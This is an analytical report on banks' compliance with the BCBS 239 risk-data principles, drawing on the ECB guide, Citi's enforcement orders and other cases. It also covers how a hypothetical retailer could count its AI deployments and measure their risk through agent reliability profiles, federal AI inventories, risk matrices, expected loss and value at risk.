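The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has since set out its demands in a guide of May 2024. The guide explains how the ECB applies national laws that implement the European Union's directive on bank capital, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB final guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024). The ECB strongly recommends that the banks make substantial progress. PwC's *EZB veröffentlicht finale Fassung des „Guide on effective risk data aggregation* (2024), a consultancy's summary in German, lists seven areas where the ECB wants action.

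The guide is more detailed than the Basel text. JWG's *Picking up the new regulatory data gauntlet* (2024) reports that the ECB wants up-to-date lineage "at attribute level", meaning for each field in a record, such as the value of the collateral on a loan. JWG, a regulatory technology firm, thought few banks could meet these expectations. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the demand is plainly heavy, because every change to a system could alter the path of many fields.

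The Basel Committee has taken a softer approach. Its January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, draws on meetings with supervisors and banks and gives no ratings, so it does not show whether more banks now comply. Data lineage is still difficult, and some banks still struggle to produce one-off reports in a crisis. At certain banks, resistance to change, "fragmented responsibilities" and too little attention from senior managers slow progress.

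The newsletter recommends practising one-off reports in good times and treating figures more cautiously when the underlying data has known faults. It does not repeat the Committee's 2023 call for capital add-ons and other tough measures. It describes meeting the aims of the principles as "a continuous effort", which sounds less like a project with a deadline than the 2013 text did.

### Citigroup's data orders

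Regulators did apply pressure to Citigroup (Citi). In October 2020 the OCC, which supervises Citi's main American bank, issued an order finding that the bank lacked a data governance programme suited to its size and complexity. Butcher (2026), in *This could be good news for Citi people*, quotes the finding and says that Citi hired thousands of people for the work that followed. According to Banking Dive, the order stemmed partly from a mistaken $900 million payment that staff had made manually to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon. The Federal Reserve also took action, and Citi paid a $400 million fine.

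In July 2024 the OCC found that Citi had still not made "sufficient and sustainable progress" and had no process for monitoring how poor data affected its reports to regulators. The OCC fined the bank $75 million, part of $136 million in total penalties. Banking Exchange's *Citibank fined 136 million over unresolved data issues* reports that Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, admitted that progress on data quality had been too slow. The OCC also amended its 2020 order to make the bank set out the money, staff and technology it was devoting to fixing the problems.

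In December 2025 the OCC withdrew that amendment as no longer necessary, but left the 2020 order in place. Citi (2025) said that most of its repair programmes had reached or nearly reached their targets. Work on data quality was evidently unfinished, since the chief financial officer named it as a focus for the following year, according to American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action*. As of October 2026, the bank hoped to send regulators an internal audit by early 2027 to persuade them to lift the orders, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

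In November 2026, news emerged that Citi's securities subsidiary in Britain had understated its risk-weighted assets by about $35 billion, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *Citi incorrectly booked trades, underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion, sources say* (2026). Regulators use risk-weighted assets, which give riskier assets more weight, to decide how much capital a bank must hold, so the $35 billion is not a loss. The subsidiary had assessed some trades with an internal model that regulators had not approved for them.

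An employee found the error in the summer, and Citi put about $3 billion into the subsidiary, according to *花旗发生350亿美元记账失误* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Citi said the subsidiary had met its minimum requirements throughout. *350亿美元风险被漏算，华尔街巨头再翻车* (2026), from the same site, puts the error at about 2.7% of the group's risk-weighted assets. It also cites the analyst Mike Mayo and his team at Wells Fargo, who thought the error minor in regulatory terms and said nobody should expect a bank to make no mistakes.

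Citi's error resembles UBS's in that the bank had recorded the trades but counted them by the wrong rule. Repairing databases does not prevent that kind of mistake unless somebody also checks which rule applies to each trade.

### Whether compliance has reduced losses

The case for BCBS 239 rests mainly on expected benefits. In 2013 the Basel Committee said that following the principles should improve decisions and make losses less likely and less severe. It believed the long-term benefits would outweigh the cost. It also told supervisors to check whether the principles were having the intended effect. The 2023 assessment rates compliance but does not test whether banks with higher ratings made better decisions or lost less money.

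The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) mentions industry studies that link more accurate data to higher revenue and profit. The 2023 draft of the guide names papers by McKinsey and Deloitte, which have a commercial interest in the finding because they sell advice to banks.

The evidence is better for smaller benefits than for avoiding losses. When regulators asked for detailed figures more often during the pandemic and other recent shocks, some banks had to return to compiling reports by hand, and supervisors doubted that they could keep this up. Other banks reduced manual work after integrating their systems. These accounts make it plausible that better risk data helps a bank respond to regulators faster. However, supervisors chose the success stories as illustrations and did not compare them with similar banks that had made no such changes.

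A stronger test would compare the ratings supervisors gave the largest banks in 2017 and 2019 with the banks' losses in the shocks that followed. One of these was the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm, which cost some of its banks billions of dollars. This comparison would come close to the fair test that was impossible for 2008, but only supervisors can make it, because the published ratings do not name the banks. The sample of about thirty banks would still be small, and a well-run bank might have both good data and cautious traders, so smaller losses might not be due to the data.

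### Weak enforcement or an unrealistic standard

One explanation for banks' slow progress is that supervisors tolerated delay. They usually responded to poor risk data with a letter or a demand for an independent review. They very rarely limited payments to shareholders, restricted a bank's business or imposed a capital add-on, even though several banks had made little progress. Banks also had strong reasons to spend their money elsewhere, and many risk data programmes were underfunded. A few banks have complied fully, so the standard can be met.

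American supervisors may now press less hard on such problems. A rule that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised in 2026 raises the bar for formally criticising a bank, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes examiners shifting their attention from process and documentation to material financial risks. Incomplete data lineage can look like a documentation problem until a crisis, when the bank urgently needs the figure. Campbell (2026) reports in *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity* that public citations by federal bank regulators had already been falling for a decade under both parties.

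The other explanation is that BCBS 239 sets a standard that large organisations cannot maintain. None of the three banks with perfect scores in 2017 still had one in 2019. Closer inspection may explain some of that, but every merger, new product or change of system can also break a link that worked the year before. The Basel Committee found that even the better banks had to keep improving their data to keep up with such changes. Citi has had six years of orders, more than $500 million in fines and a chief executive who made the work a priority, and it still has not satisfied its regulators. This casts doubt on the idea that tougher enforcement would have solved the problem, although Citi is only one bank and started from a poor position.

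Weak enforcement probably explains much of the early delay, when banks could miss the 2016 deadline with few consequences, but it explains less of what happened later. Few banks seem likely to comply fully with all eleven principles at once, and fewer still to remain compliant as they change. The underlying ability is still realistic, however. A bank that cannot fully trace the data behind minor figures can still report its exposure to a failing counterparty within a day, and supervisors can test that ability repeatedly with fire drills.

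Fire drills work for banks partly because both sides know what the question refers to. A counterparty is a legal entity, and each one can have a unique code under an international identifier system that was still being developed when the Committee wrote BCBS 239. If Calder's board asked which AI deployments depended on a particular hosted model, its teams would first have to agree on what counts as one deployment.

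## What counts as one AI deployment

Calder has 40 AI deployments, but an employee who counted models would report 12, and one who counted agents would report 9. Both could be right. However, the company can't reliably add or compare figures from teams that counted different things, so it has to choose a unit before it calculates a total.

### Six ways to count the same AI

| Unit | What counts as one | Calder's total | What the total hides |
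|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained system, however many products call it | 12 | That 24 deployments depend on one of the 12 |
| Product | A piece of software that Calder bought or built | 27 | The different permissions that teams give the same software |
| Use case | A business purpose, such as handling refunds | 33 | How many separate systems serve each purpose |
| Deployment | A configuration of model, tools, permissions and data, with an owner and a stated use | 40 | What the deployments share, unless each entry records it |
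| Agent | A system that takes actions as well as producing text or scores | 9 | The 31 deployments that take no action themselves |
| Platform | A shared system on which teams build or run their own AI | 3 | How much runs on each platform, and everything that runs elsewhere |

Suppose Calder sets up its refund software a second time, for furniture orders. This version handles 50 requests a day and can pay up to $2,000 on each without approval, so a fault that made it always pay the maximum could cost $100,000 a day. Calder's counts of deployments and agents would rise, but its counts of models, products, use cases and platforms would stay the same.

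Counting only agents would include this case but miss others. The model that scores applicants for Calder's store card takes no action itself, but a fault in it could lead the company to unfairly reject thousands of customers.

The deployment is the best unit for an inventory because permissions largely determine what can go wrong, and the owner is the person who can fix it. The other units are still worth recording for each deployment. If every entry names the model, product, purpose and platform, Calder's staff can regroup the 40 entries to find the 24 that depend on the hosted language model. They couldn't identify the 40 deployments from a list of 12 models. The drawback is that Calder has to maintain 40 entries instead of 12, and permissions change more often than models do.

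### The Agent Reliability Profile

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each AI agent that a financial firm runs. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC and now works with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops tests for AI. The paper is a September 2026 working draft, and the team has yet to try the idea on real deployments.

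They also take the deployment as their unit. To identify one, a firm records the model and its version, the software that runs it as an agent, the tools the agent can use, its credentials, the environment it runs in, its accountable owner and when this setup was in force. If several agents work together, the firm also records which can give work to which. A supplier's own tests of a product count only as supporting evidence, because an agent that can only read data in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live accounts.

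The firm then claims that the agent works reliably within limits of four kinds, which the authors call axes:

- The autonomy tier (T) describes how much the agent does without a person.
- The operational design domain (O) is the setting, including the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The term comes from automated driving, where the safe level of automation depends on operating conditions. The authors list 52 possible use cases in finance and expect to add more.
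- The action classes are the kinds of thing the agent may do (A⁺) and may not do (A⁻). There are twelve, running from reading data, through moving money, to creating other agents.
- The control envelope (C) is the set of safeguards around the agent, such as spending caps, approval steps, logs and ways to reverse a change. The authors list 55.

They write the scope of a deployment D as S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C). For Calder's refund agent, the domain might be refunds on online orders. The permitted actions would include reading orders, writing to customers and paying refunds, and the prohibited ones would include changing a store-card account. The controls would include the $200 cap. If testers found that the agent could change a store-card account, the claim would be false even if it had handled every refund correctly.

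The autonomy tiers run from T0 to T4, with a separate status, U, for agents that are unprofiled.

| Tier | What the agent does | What happens if it cannot continue | A refund agent at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, but takes no action | A person is already doing the task | Summarises a complaint for an employee |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each at a person's request | The person carries on | Drafts one reply when an employee asks |
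| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person carries on | Prepares a refund and waits for an employee to approve it |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within its limits and asks for help when uncertain | A person takes over after a handoff | Pays most refunds and passes difficult cases to an employee |
| T4 | Works without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system moves to a safe state that the firm has tested | Pays or declines refunds up to $200 and halts if something fails |
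| U | Unknown, because nobody has specified its limits, permitted actions or fallback | Unknown | Starts paying refunds before anyone has set its limits |

Calder's refund agent is at T3. If Calder changed the settings so that an employee had to approve every payment, the agent would nominally be at T2. But if the employee approved 600 refunds a shift, spent two seconds on each and never rejected one, Hsu and colleagues would still class the agent as T3, because they judge the tier by what people actually do. To check, they suggest adding harmless but incorrect proposals to the queue and measuring how many the reviewer catches.

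The tiers do not rank agents by danger. An agent at T4 with a well-tested safe state may be safer than one at T3 whose human backup has stopped paying attention. A read-only agent that works entirely alone may be less risky than an assistant that drafts bank transfers for one-click approval, depending on how sensitive the data is.

### Evidence and expiry

A Profile can have one of three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the firm compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings without running any tests, and a named owner signs it. At Level 2, the firm tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs those tests. If Calder's policy allows an agent only to read customer records but the agent's credentials also allow it to change them, a Level 1 Profile should record the conflict. Level 2 testing would establish whether the agent can change the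 records.

The level can differ between axes, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has verified the autonomy tier (Level 3), Calder has tested the domain and the actions (Level 2), and nobody has tested the controls (Level 1), the headline is min{3, 2, 2, 1} = 1. This stops a firm from using strong evidence on one axis to make weak evidence on another look better. The paper treats safety requirements similarly, as pass-or-fail conditions that good average performance cannot offset.

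Two firms' results are not comparable at any of these levels, because each firm tests in its own environment. One proposed solution is a separate benchmark, in which an assessor runs agents from different firms through the same hidden scenarios.

Every Profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it early, such as a new purpose, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of an important safeguard, or a model update that could alter behaviour the firm has tested. The two sample Profiles in the paper last a month at most. Monthly renewal for Calder's 9 agents would mean 108 renewals a year, so Profiles are practical only if renewal is largely automatic.

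Hsu and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. A Profile describes an agent at one moment, but agents keep changing, and no test environment reproduces the full complexity of real operations. Levels 1 and 2 rely on firms to assess themselves, and firms have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. Nobody yet knows which patterns in an approval log distinguish careful review from habitual approval, and employers could misuse such measurements to punish staff. The categories will need constant updating. Firms with old computer systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can reach.

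The Profile also covers only operational reliability and leaves fairness, explainability, data governance, consumer law and cybersecurity to other frameworks, so Calder's privacy, legal and security teams would still need their own reviews. They could attach those reviews to the same deployment identity, which would solve the problem of matching their lists. Calder would also need another kind of record for the 31 deployments that are not agents.

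The first proposed test is whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. If they do not, counts from different firms will not be comparable, however carefully each firm compiles its own. The proposal also includes considering stopping if Level 1 Profiles turn out to be expensive to produce or of no use in decisions.

### Thousands of agents on one platform

BNY, a large American bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform, Eliza, which supports more than 125 live AI use cases. Hsu and colleagues take these figures from a case study by OpenAI, one of BNY's suppliers. The bank could count one platform, about 125 use cases or, if each of those employees had built a single agent, 20,000 agents.

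BNY could probably generate a Profile for every agent automatically, but combining them would not show the bank's overall risk. Central software on such a platform determines which tools and data each agent can reach, so a Profile of the agent alone would contain little information about its risk.

Including the platform's safeguards in every Profile creates a different problem. Suppose Calder opened one of its platforms to all employees, who built 300 agents, and the platform prevented every agent from reading payment card numbers. Calder would have 300 records of one safeguard, and a board that read them as 300 separate checks would be far too confident. A fault in a shared component could also affect every agent at once without appearing in any of their Profiles.

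A single ordinary Profile for the whole platform would not work either, because employees can use the platform for almost anything and the available tools vary between sessions. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a Platform Baseline Profile, in which the firm claims only that no agent on the platform can exceed a maximum autonomy tier, take actions outside a permitted set, or reach data outside its session's boundary. Software must enforce these limits, since a written policy would not stop an agent, and the platform must keep a permanent record of what each session was allowed to do. A single session that broke a limit would disprove the claim.

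Each agent would still have its own Profile, linked to the platform's. An independent assessor could verify the platform once, while most of the agents on it stayed at Level 1. If the platform's Profile became void, the Profiles of all the agents on it would also become void.

This makes thousands of agents manageable, but one mistaken claim about the platform undermines the assurance for every agent on it. According to the paper, nobody has settled how to test such a claim across a large number of agents. A platform's Profile also covers only containment, so all 300 of Calder's agents could stay within their limits and still give customers wrong answers.

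Calder should report the platform and its 300 agents alongside its 40 deployments, not combine them into a total of 340. An employee's agent that summarises meeting notes should not count the same as the refund agent. If one of the 300 began paying out money or writing to customers, Calder could give it a full entry and count it as the 41st deployment.

### Features, updates and unapproved use

Taken literally, the definition of a deployment leaves out some of the AI that a company most needs to find. Suppose the supplier of Calder's recruitment software adds a feature that ranks job applicants and switches it on for every customer. Nobody at Calder has stated a use for it or agreed to own it, so a strict reader could leave it off the list of deployments, even though it already affects who gets an interview.

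Hsu and colleagues treat unprofiled status (U) as a finding that requires the firm to fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk. Calder could apply the same rule to all kinds of AI and list the ranking feature with its owner and purpose marked as missing. The definition would then describe a complete entry, but incomplete entries would still count towards the total.

Separate entries for very common features may not be worth the effort. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects AI inventories from American federal agencies, decided that requiring a separate report for every use of AI in off-the-shelf commercial products was "impracticable". Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies instead certify each year that such uses exist. This is reasonable for a spelling assistant, but off-the-shelf software can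 also include a ranking feature. A company that takes the same approach should make an exception for features that affect decisions about people or money.

Suppose the firm hosting Calder's language model updates the model without telling anyone. The Profile includes the model version in a deployment's identity, so the refund agent has arguably become a new deployment. This makes sense for assurance, because the old test results may no longer hold, but it would inflate the count. With monthly updates, the 24 deployments that use the model would become 288 over a year. Calder needs an identifier that each deployment keeps for as long as it serves the same purpose, and a version number that changes with its configuration. The total would then stay at 40, with 24 entries marked for retesting.

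Calder can mark them only if it notices the update. In one of the paper's examples, when a vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the agent's Profile until it can retest, and the governance committee sees this the same day, but somebody has to tell the bank about the release. Calder's supplier may not know about the change either, since another firm hosts the model. A short expiry period limits how long Calder can rely on outdated tests. Calder could also run the same sample complaints every night and investigate when the answers change.

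Unapproved use is harder still to count. An employee might paste customers' complaints into a personal chatbot account and send the customers its answers. Calder did not configure the chatbot and cannot change its permissions, and the employee has little reason to report it. But the practice could expose private data or mislead customers. Calder could make one unprofiled entry for the practice, because any figure for the number of employees doing it would be a guess. Network records and expense claims may reveal some of this use, but neither would show what people do on their own phones. Calder should therefore record the extent as "unknown" rather than as zero, the figure that appeared in UBS's reports.

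### How the definition of a model leaves a gap

The US guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, shows how a definition can remove risks from a total. In April 2026 it replaced the Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance and added the word "complex" to the definition of a model. The OCC explains that the definition now excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI.

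The regulators still recommend assessing model risk in aggregate, but a bank that follows the guidance as written will include only the models the guidance covers. At Calder, this would leave out all 24 deployments that call the hosted language model, because the guidance excludes generative AI. The model risk team could examine at most 16 of the 40 deployments for common weaknesses, and would miss the largest group that shares a model.

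The case for the exclusion is that methods for checking a statistical estimate fit an agent badly, and that rules written for today's agents could soon be out of date. For the excluded tools, the regulators write that a bank's own way of managing risk "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" (quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, 2026). This leaves each bank to choose its own unit and controls. Hsu and colleagues think the exclusion has given banks more flexibility but left a vacuum in what supervisors expect of them.

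In April, the regulators promised a request for information on banks' use of AI in "the near future". By early December 2026, it had not appeared in the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026) or *2026 Bulletins* (2026).

Examiners have begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report that PYMNTS relayed in June in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

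The OCC's framework for examiners, published in November, partly fills the gap because it mainly covers generative and agentic AI. It also takes a better approach to classification. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. SR 26-2 would not count the agent as a model, because it follows fixed rules, and would not count the drafting tool either if it is generative. A definition based on technique can therefore exclude a system that a classification based on consequences would rank among the riskiest.

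However, the framework does not restore a total for AI risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and says that it is "not inferring any requirement to aggregate" AI risk. It expects banks to include AI's contribution within existing categories, such as credit and operational risk. This avoids counting the same loss as both AI risk and credit risk. But a bank cannot work out AI's contribution to any category unless it knows where it uses AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC says only that a complete inventory "may" support governance, and adds that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

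### How complete real inventories are

American federal agencies offer the best public test of whether a large organisation can list its AI. They have three things that few companies have together: a legal duty to report their AI use cases every year, instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how to do it, and checks on some of the results by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

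The latest US federal AI inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Only 1,818 were in use or on trial, because agencies also list projects still in development (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). The total seems to leave out the AI in off-the-shelf products that agencies only have to certify. For example, the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) has separate files for individual and consolidated use cases.

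Even the growth rate is uncertain. The figures above imply a rise of 105%, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 69%, with 41 agencies reporting. Both sources give the same 2025 total, so their 2024 totals must differ. The Brookings growth rate implies about 2,100 use cases in 2024. Agencies may have added entries after the 2024 list first came out, and some of the 56 agencies may have reported that they had no use cases.

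NASA's list grew from about 18 use cases to 425, which accounts for more than a fifth of the increase on either basis. When the news site FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings whether the government-wide rise reflected better reporting or new uses, she answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." A board whose company's total doubled would face the same question, and could answer it only if each entry recorded both when the system came into use and when it was listed.

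GAO's audits have repeatedly found errors and omissions in agencies' AI inventories. For the 2022 fiscal year, only 5 of 20 agencies gave comprehensive information for every use case they reported. The other 15 had incomplete and inaccurate data. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven use cases, none close to full implementation.

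The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a much longer list, with 126 active use cases in June 2025. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the list left out some of the ways the IRS was using AI. The public could see at most 61 of the 126, because the other 65 were too sensitive to publish or were research projects exempt from publication.

These audits show that entries are missing, but not how many, and an auditor who finds no unlisted systems may have looked in the wrong place. Brookings notes that inventories are self-reported and that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. The inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting initiative that worked across agencies. Some use cases have no unique identifier, so nobody can reliably follow them from one year to the next, and Calder's four lists have the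 same fault.

The inventories are still worth having because GAO needed them to show how quickly generative AI was spreading through the government. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that the number of AI use cases at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI use cases rose from 32 to 282, accounting for almost half of the increase. An incomplete list can reveal a trend like this if agencies' reporting habits stay roughly the same, but it is poor evidence that a particular risk is absent.

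Even a complete inventory can count two AI uses equally when one could do more harm, which is a larger problem than missing entries. For example, the IRS uses AI to help choose which taxpayers to audit and to answer taxpayers' questions. An inventory can count each as one use case, although a mistake in the first could subject thousands of people to unwarranted audits.

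## Whether different kinds of AI risk can be put on one scale

A bank can add a $2 billion loan to $5 billion of securities because both figures are in dollars, and the total is meaningful even though it may mislead. Calder has no common unit for its AI risks. Even with a complete inventory, it could not get a meaningful total by adding up the customer records one deployment might leak and the job applicants another might unfairly reject.

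Calder could count each kind of harm separately, although equal counts do not always represent equal harm.

| Harm | What Calder could count | Why equal counts can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy breach | Customer records exposed | One record may hold an email address and another a complaint about a medical product |
| Discrimination | Applicants unfairly rejected | Losing a job usually matters more than losing a store card |
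| Security failure | Hours of lost service | An hour in December costs a retailer more than an hour in February |
| Physical harm | Injuries from the AI that directs warehouse forklifts | A bruise and a death are each one injury |
| Misuse | Frauds that criminals commit through Calder's agents | One fraud may take $200 from Calder and another a customer's savings |

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, explain why money works as a common unit of risk for banks and object to using it in the same way for AI agents. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. A bank's losses share a unit with the capital it holds against them, so a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. A bank can also replace lost money later, but many AI harms cannot be repaired this way. Calder can pay a refund that its agent wrongly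 refused, but it cannot take back customer records once a thief has copied them. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible exchange rate between an exposed record, a dollar and a compliance breach, and they warn that fixing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant".

### Scores out of 25

Companies often score risks instead of choosing a unit to measure them in. An assessor rates a risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 each, then multiplies the two ratings. The possible results form a five-by-five grid called a risk matrix. A privacy breach and a forklift accident can both score 12, which makes them look comparable.

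Suppose Calder gives a likelihood of 1 to anything below 5% a year and a 5 to anything above 80%. For severity, a 1 means a loss below $100,000 and a 5 means a loss above $10 million. Two of its risks get the same score:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 90% chance of losing $10,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 | $9,000 |
| A 1% chance of losing $50 million | 1 | 5 | 5 | $500,000 |

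Both risks score 5, but the expected loss (probability multiplied by amount) is more than 55 times larger for the second. Adding scores makes the problem worse. Ten risks like the first would score 50 in total, ten times the score of the second, but their combined expected loss would be $90,000, less than a fifth of the second's.

The scores cannot be added because they are ranks. A severity of 5 is worse than a severity of 1, but that does not make it five times as bad. Broad bands also hide large differences. A 4% chance of losing $500 million would also score 5, although its expected loss is $20 million. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) discusses 24 problems with these grids, including the grouping of very different amounts into one band, and recommends replacing the grids with fully quantitative methods.

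Even the order of the risks can depend on an arbitrary choice, because some companies give the worst risks the highest numbers and others give them the lowest. A review of 30 papers that promoted risk matrices, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found that switching between these conventions can reverse a ranking. For example, if 5 is the worst rating and likelihood is multiplied by severity, a risk rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity scores 5, and ranks below a risk rated 3 and 2, which scores 6. If 1 is the worst rating instead, the same risks score 1 × 5 = 5 and 3 × 4 = 12. Lower scores are now worse, so the first risk ranks as the worse of the two.

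Risk matrices may still help a team decide what to discuss first. But Cox (2008) pointed out in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that the matrices had become popular in fields from counterterrorism to highway construction with little rigorous research on whether they improved decisions.

Some newer tools for assessing AI risk use similar scores. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how much it can do without supervision and whether people can undo its actions. The tool averages the scores, but a single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so low scores on the other eleven dimensions cannot offset it. The average hardly matters, because any score of 2 already makes an agent at least medium risk, and an agent with no 2s or 3s averages exactly 1.

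This is a cautious way to decide which agents need stricter controls, but it separates the riskiest agents poorly. Any agent that could cause harm on a "public-facing" scale scores 3 for that dimension. Calder's refund agent and a chatbot that only gives customers its shops' opening times could therefore both be in the high tier. A count of high-tier agents would not show the board how much harm those agents could do.

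### Expected loss in money

Expected losses can be added, even if one event makes another more likely. Calder's two risks above have a combined expected loss of $509,000 a year. Finding a probability and a cost for each event is the difficult part.

Nagaraj and Lee break the calculation for an AI agent into three factors: the probability of a harmful action, its severity and the number of people or accounts it reaches. If the chance of a harmful action is *h* at each step, the chance of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. Suppose Calder has an agent that pays refunds to customers in batches of 1,000. Each batch takes ten steps, and at each step there is a 0.1% chance that the agent wrongly pays every customer in the batch $200. The chance of an error in a batch is about 1%. If Calder has a 50% chance of noticing the error in time, and an 80% chance of recovering the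 money when it does, it can expect to recover 40% and lose $120 per customer. The expected loss is 1% × $120 × 1,000, or about $1,200 a batch.

Multiplying averages can underestimate the expected loss, because an attacker may make an error more likely, delay its discovery and spread it to more accounts at the same time. In one illustrative example, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the figure this method gives.

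Misuse is harder to estimate because it depends on what attackers try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, then asks experts how much AI would add. The experts use evidence such as a model's benchmark scores to estimate values including the chance that each step of an attack succeeds and the damage done. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of total losses. The spread reflects the experts' uncertainty and disagreement, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share.

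Even a good estimate of a harm's probability does not determine how much weight the harm should get. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as expected harm and gives each part of that risk a budget, but someone still has to specify, for each field of use, how to measure harm and how much is acceptable.

An average also doesn't show how bad one event could be. Calder's second risk has an average loss of $500,000 a year, but Calder would lose nothing in most years and $50 million in a bad one, which might bankrupt it.

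### Value at risk

Banks use tail measures to describe unusually bad outcomes. The best known is value at risk (VaR), the estimate UBS relied on. A company's 95% VaR for a year is the smallest loss that it has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. If Calder's 95% VaR is $1 million, it should lose more than $1 million in at most one year in twenty.

Value at risk (VaR) ignores how far losses could exceed the figure it gives. Calder's 1% chance of losing $50 million has a 95% VaR of zero, because Calder would lose nothing in 99 years out of 100. The 90% chance of losing $10,000 has a VaR of $10,000. A board that relied on VaR would therefore focus on the $10,000 risk, even though the $50 million risk matters more.

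The VaR of several deployments combined can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two unrelated deployments each have a 4% chance of losing $1 million in a year. Each has a 95% VaR of zero, since the chance of any loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so their combined VaR is $1 million. A company could therefore face a substantial risk even if forty teams each truthfully reported a VaR of zero.

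Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, avoids this fault. In the example it is $800,000 for each deployment and about $1.03 million for the two together, which is less than the $1.6 million sum. It also reflects the $50 million risk, for which it is $10 million. But it depends heavily on estimates of rare events, for which Calder has the least evidence.

Researchers have begun to apply these measures to AI agents. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) uses both for chains of agents, in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input. *Belief at Risk* (2026) combines expected shortfall with measures of an agent's uncertainty, then reduces the result according to how well the company's controls work. It can do this separately for privacy, compliance and cybersecurity. The reduced figure resembles a bank's net exposure and has the same weakness.

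Both methods still require a common unit. Before anyone can calculate the worst 5% of losses across several kinds of harm, someone has to decide how large a loss a privacy breach or an unfair decision represents.

### Pricing harm through fines

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) proposes pricing harm to people's rights by the fines a company expects for it. Such harm is hard to measure, but regulators have to estimate it when they fine a company. A company could therefore estimate its expected fines by studying how regulators punish privacy breaches and discrimination.

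In the paper's example, criminals corrupt the data behind a system that ranks people, so that it favours men over women. The most likely values are five attacks a year, $4,000 of lost productivity from each successful attack, and an 80% chance that each successful attack also leads to $8,000 in fines. If every attack succeeded, the loss would be 5 × ($4,000 + 0.8 × $8,000) = $52,000 a year, with fines making up more than 60%. Enríquez gives each input a range and runs 1,000 simulations, which produce an expected annual loss of $55,884.

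The proposed "AI-VaR" is $81,589 at a 95% confidence level. However, Enríquez first discards the lowest and highest tenths of the simulated losses because the results there were unstable. The 95th percentile of what remains is only about the 86th percentile of the full set, so losses would exceed the AI-VaR in roughly 14% of simulated years, nearly three times the 5% that a 95% confidence level implies. Running more simulations would probably have made the results more stable without removing the largest losses, which a tail measure is supposed to describe.

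These faults in the calculation can be fixed, but using fines to measure harm is a deeper problem. Suppose Calder's store-card model unfairly rejects 1,000 applicants and the company expects a 5% chance of a $200,000 fine. The harm enters the total as $10,000. If the regulator loses staff and the chance of a fine falls to 1%, the figure drops to $2,000, even though the same 1,000 people have been rejected. Expected fines are a reasonable estimate of what discrimination could cost Calder but a poor measure of the harm to applicants, and exposure includes both.

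### Rolling up risk registers

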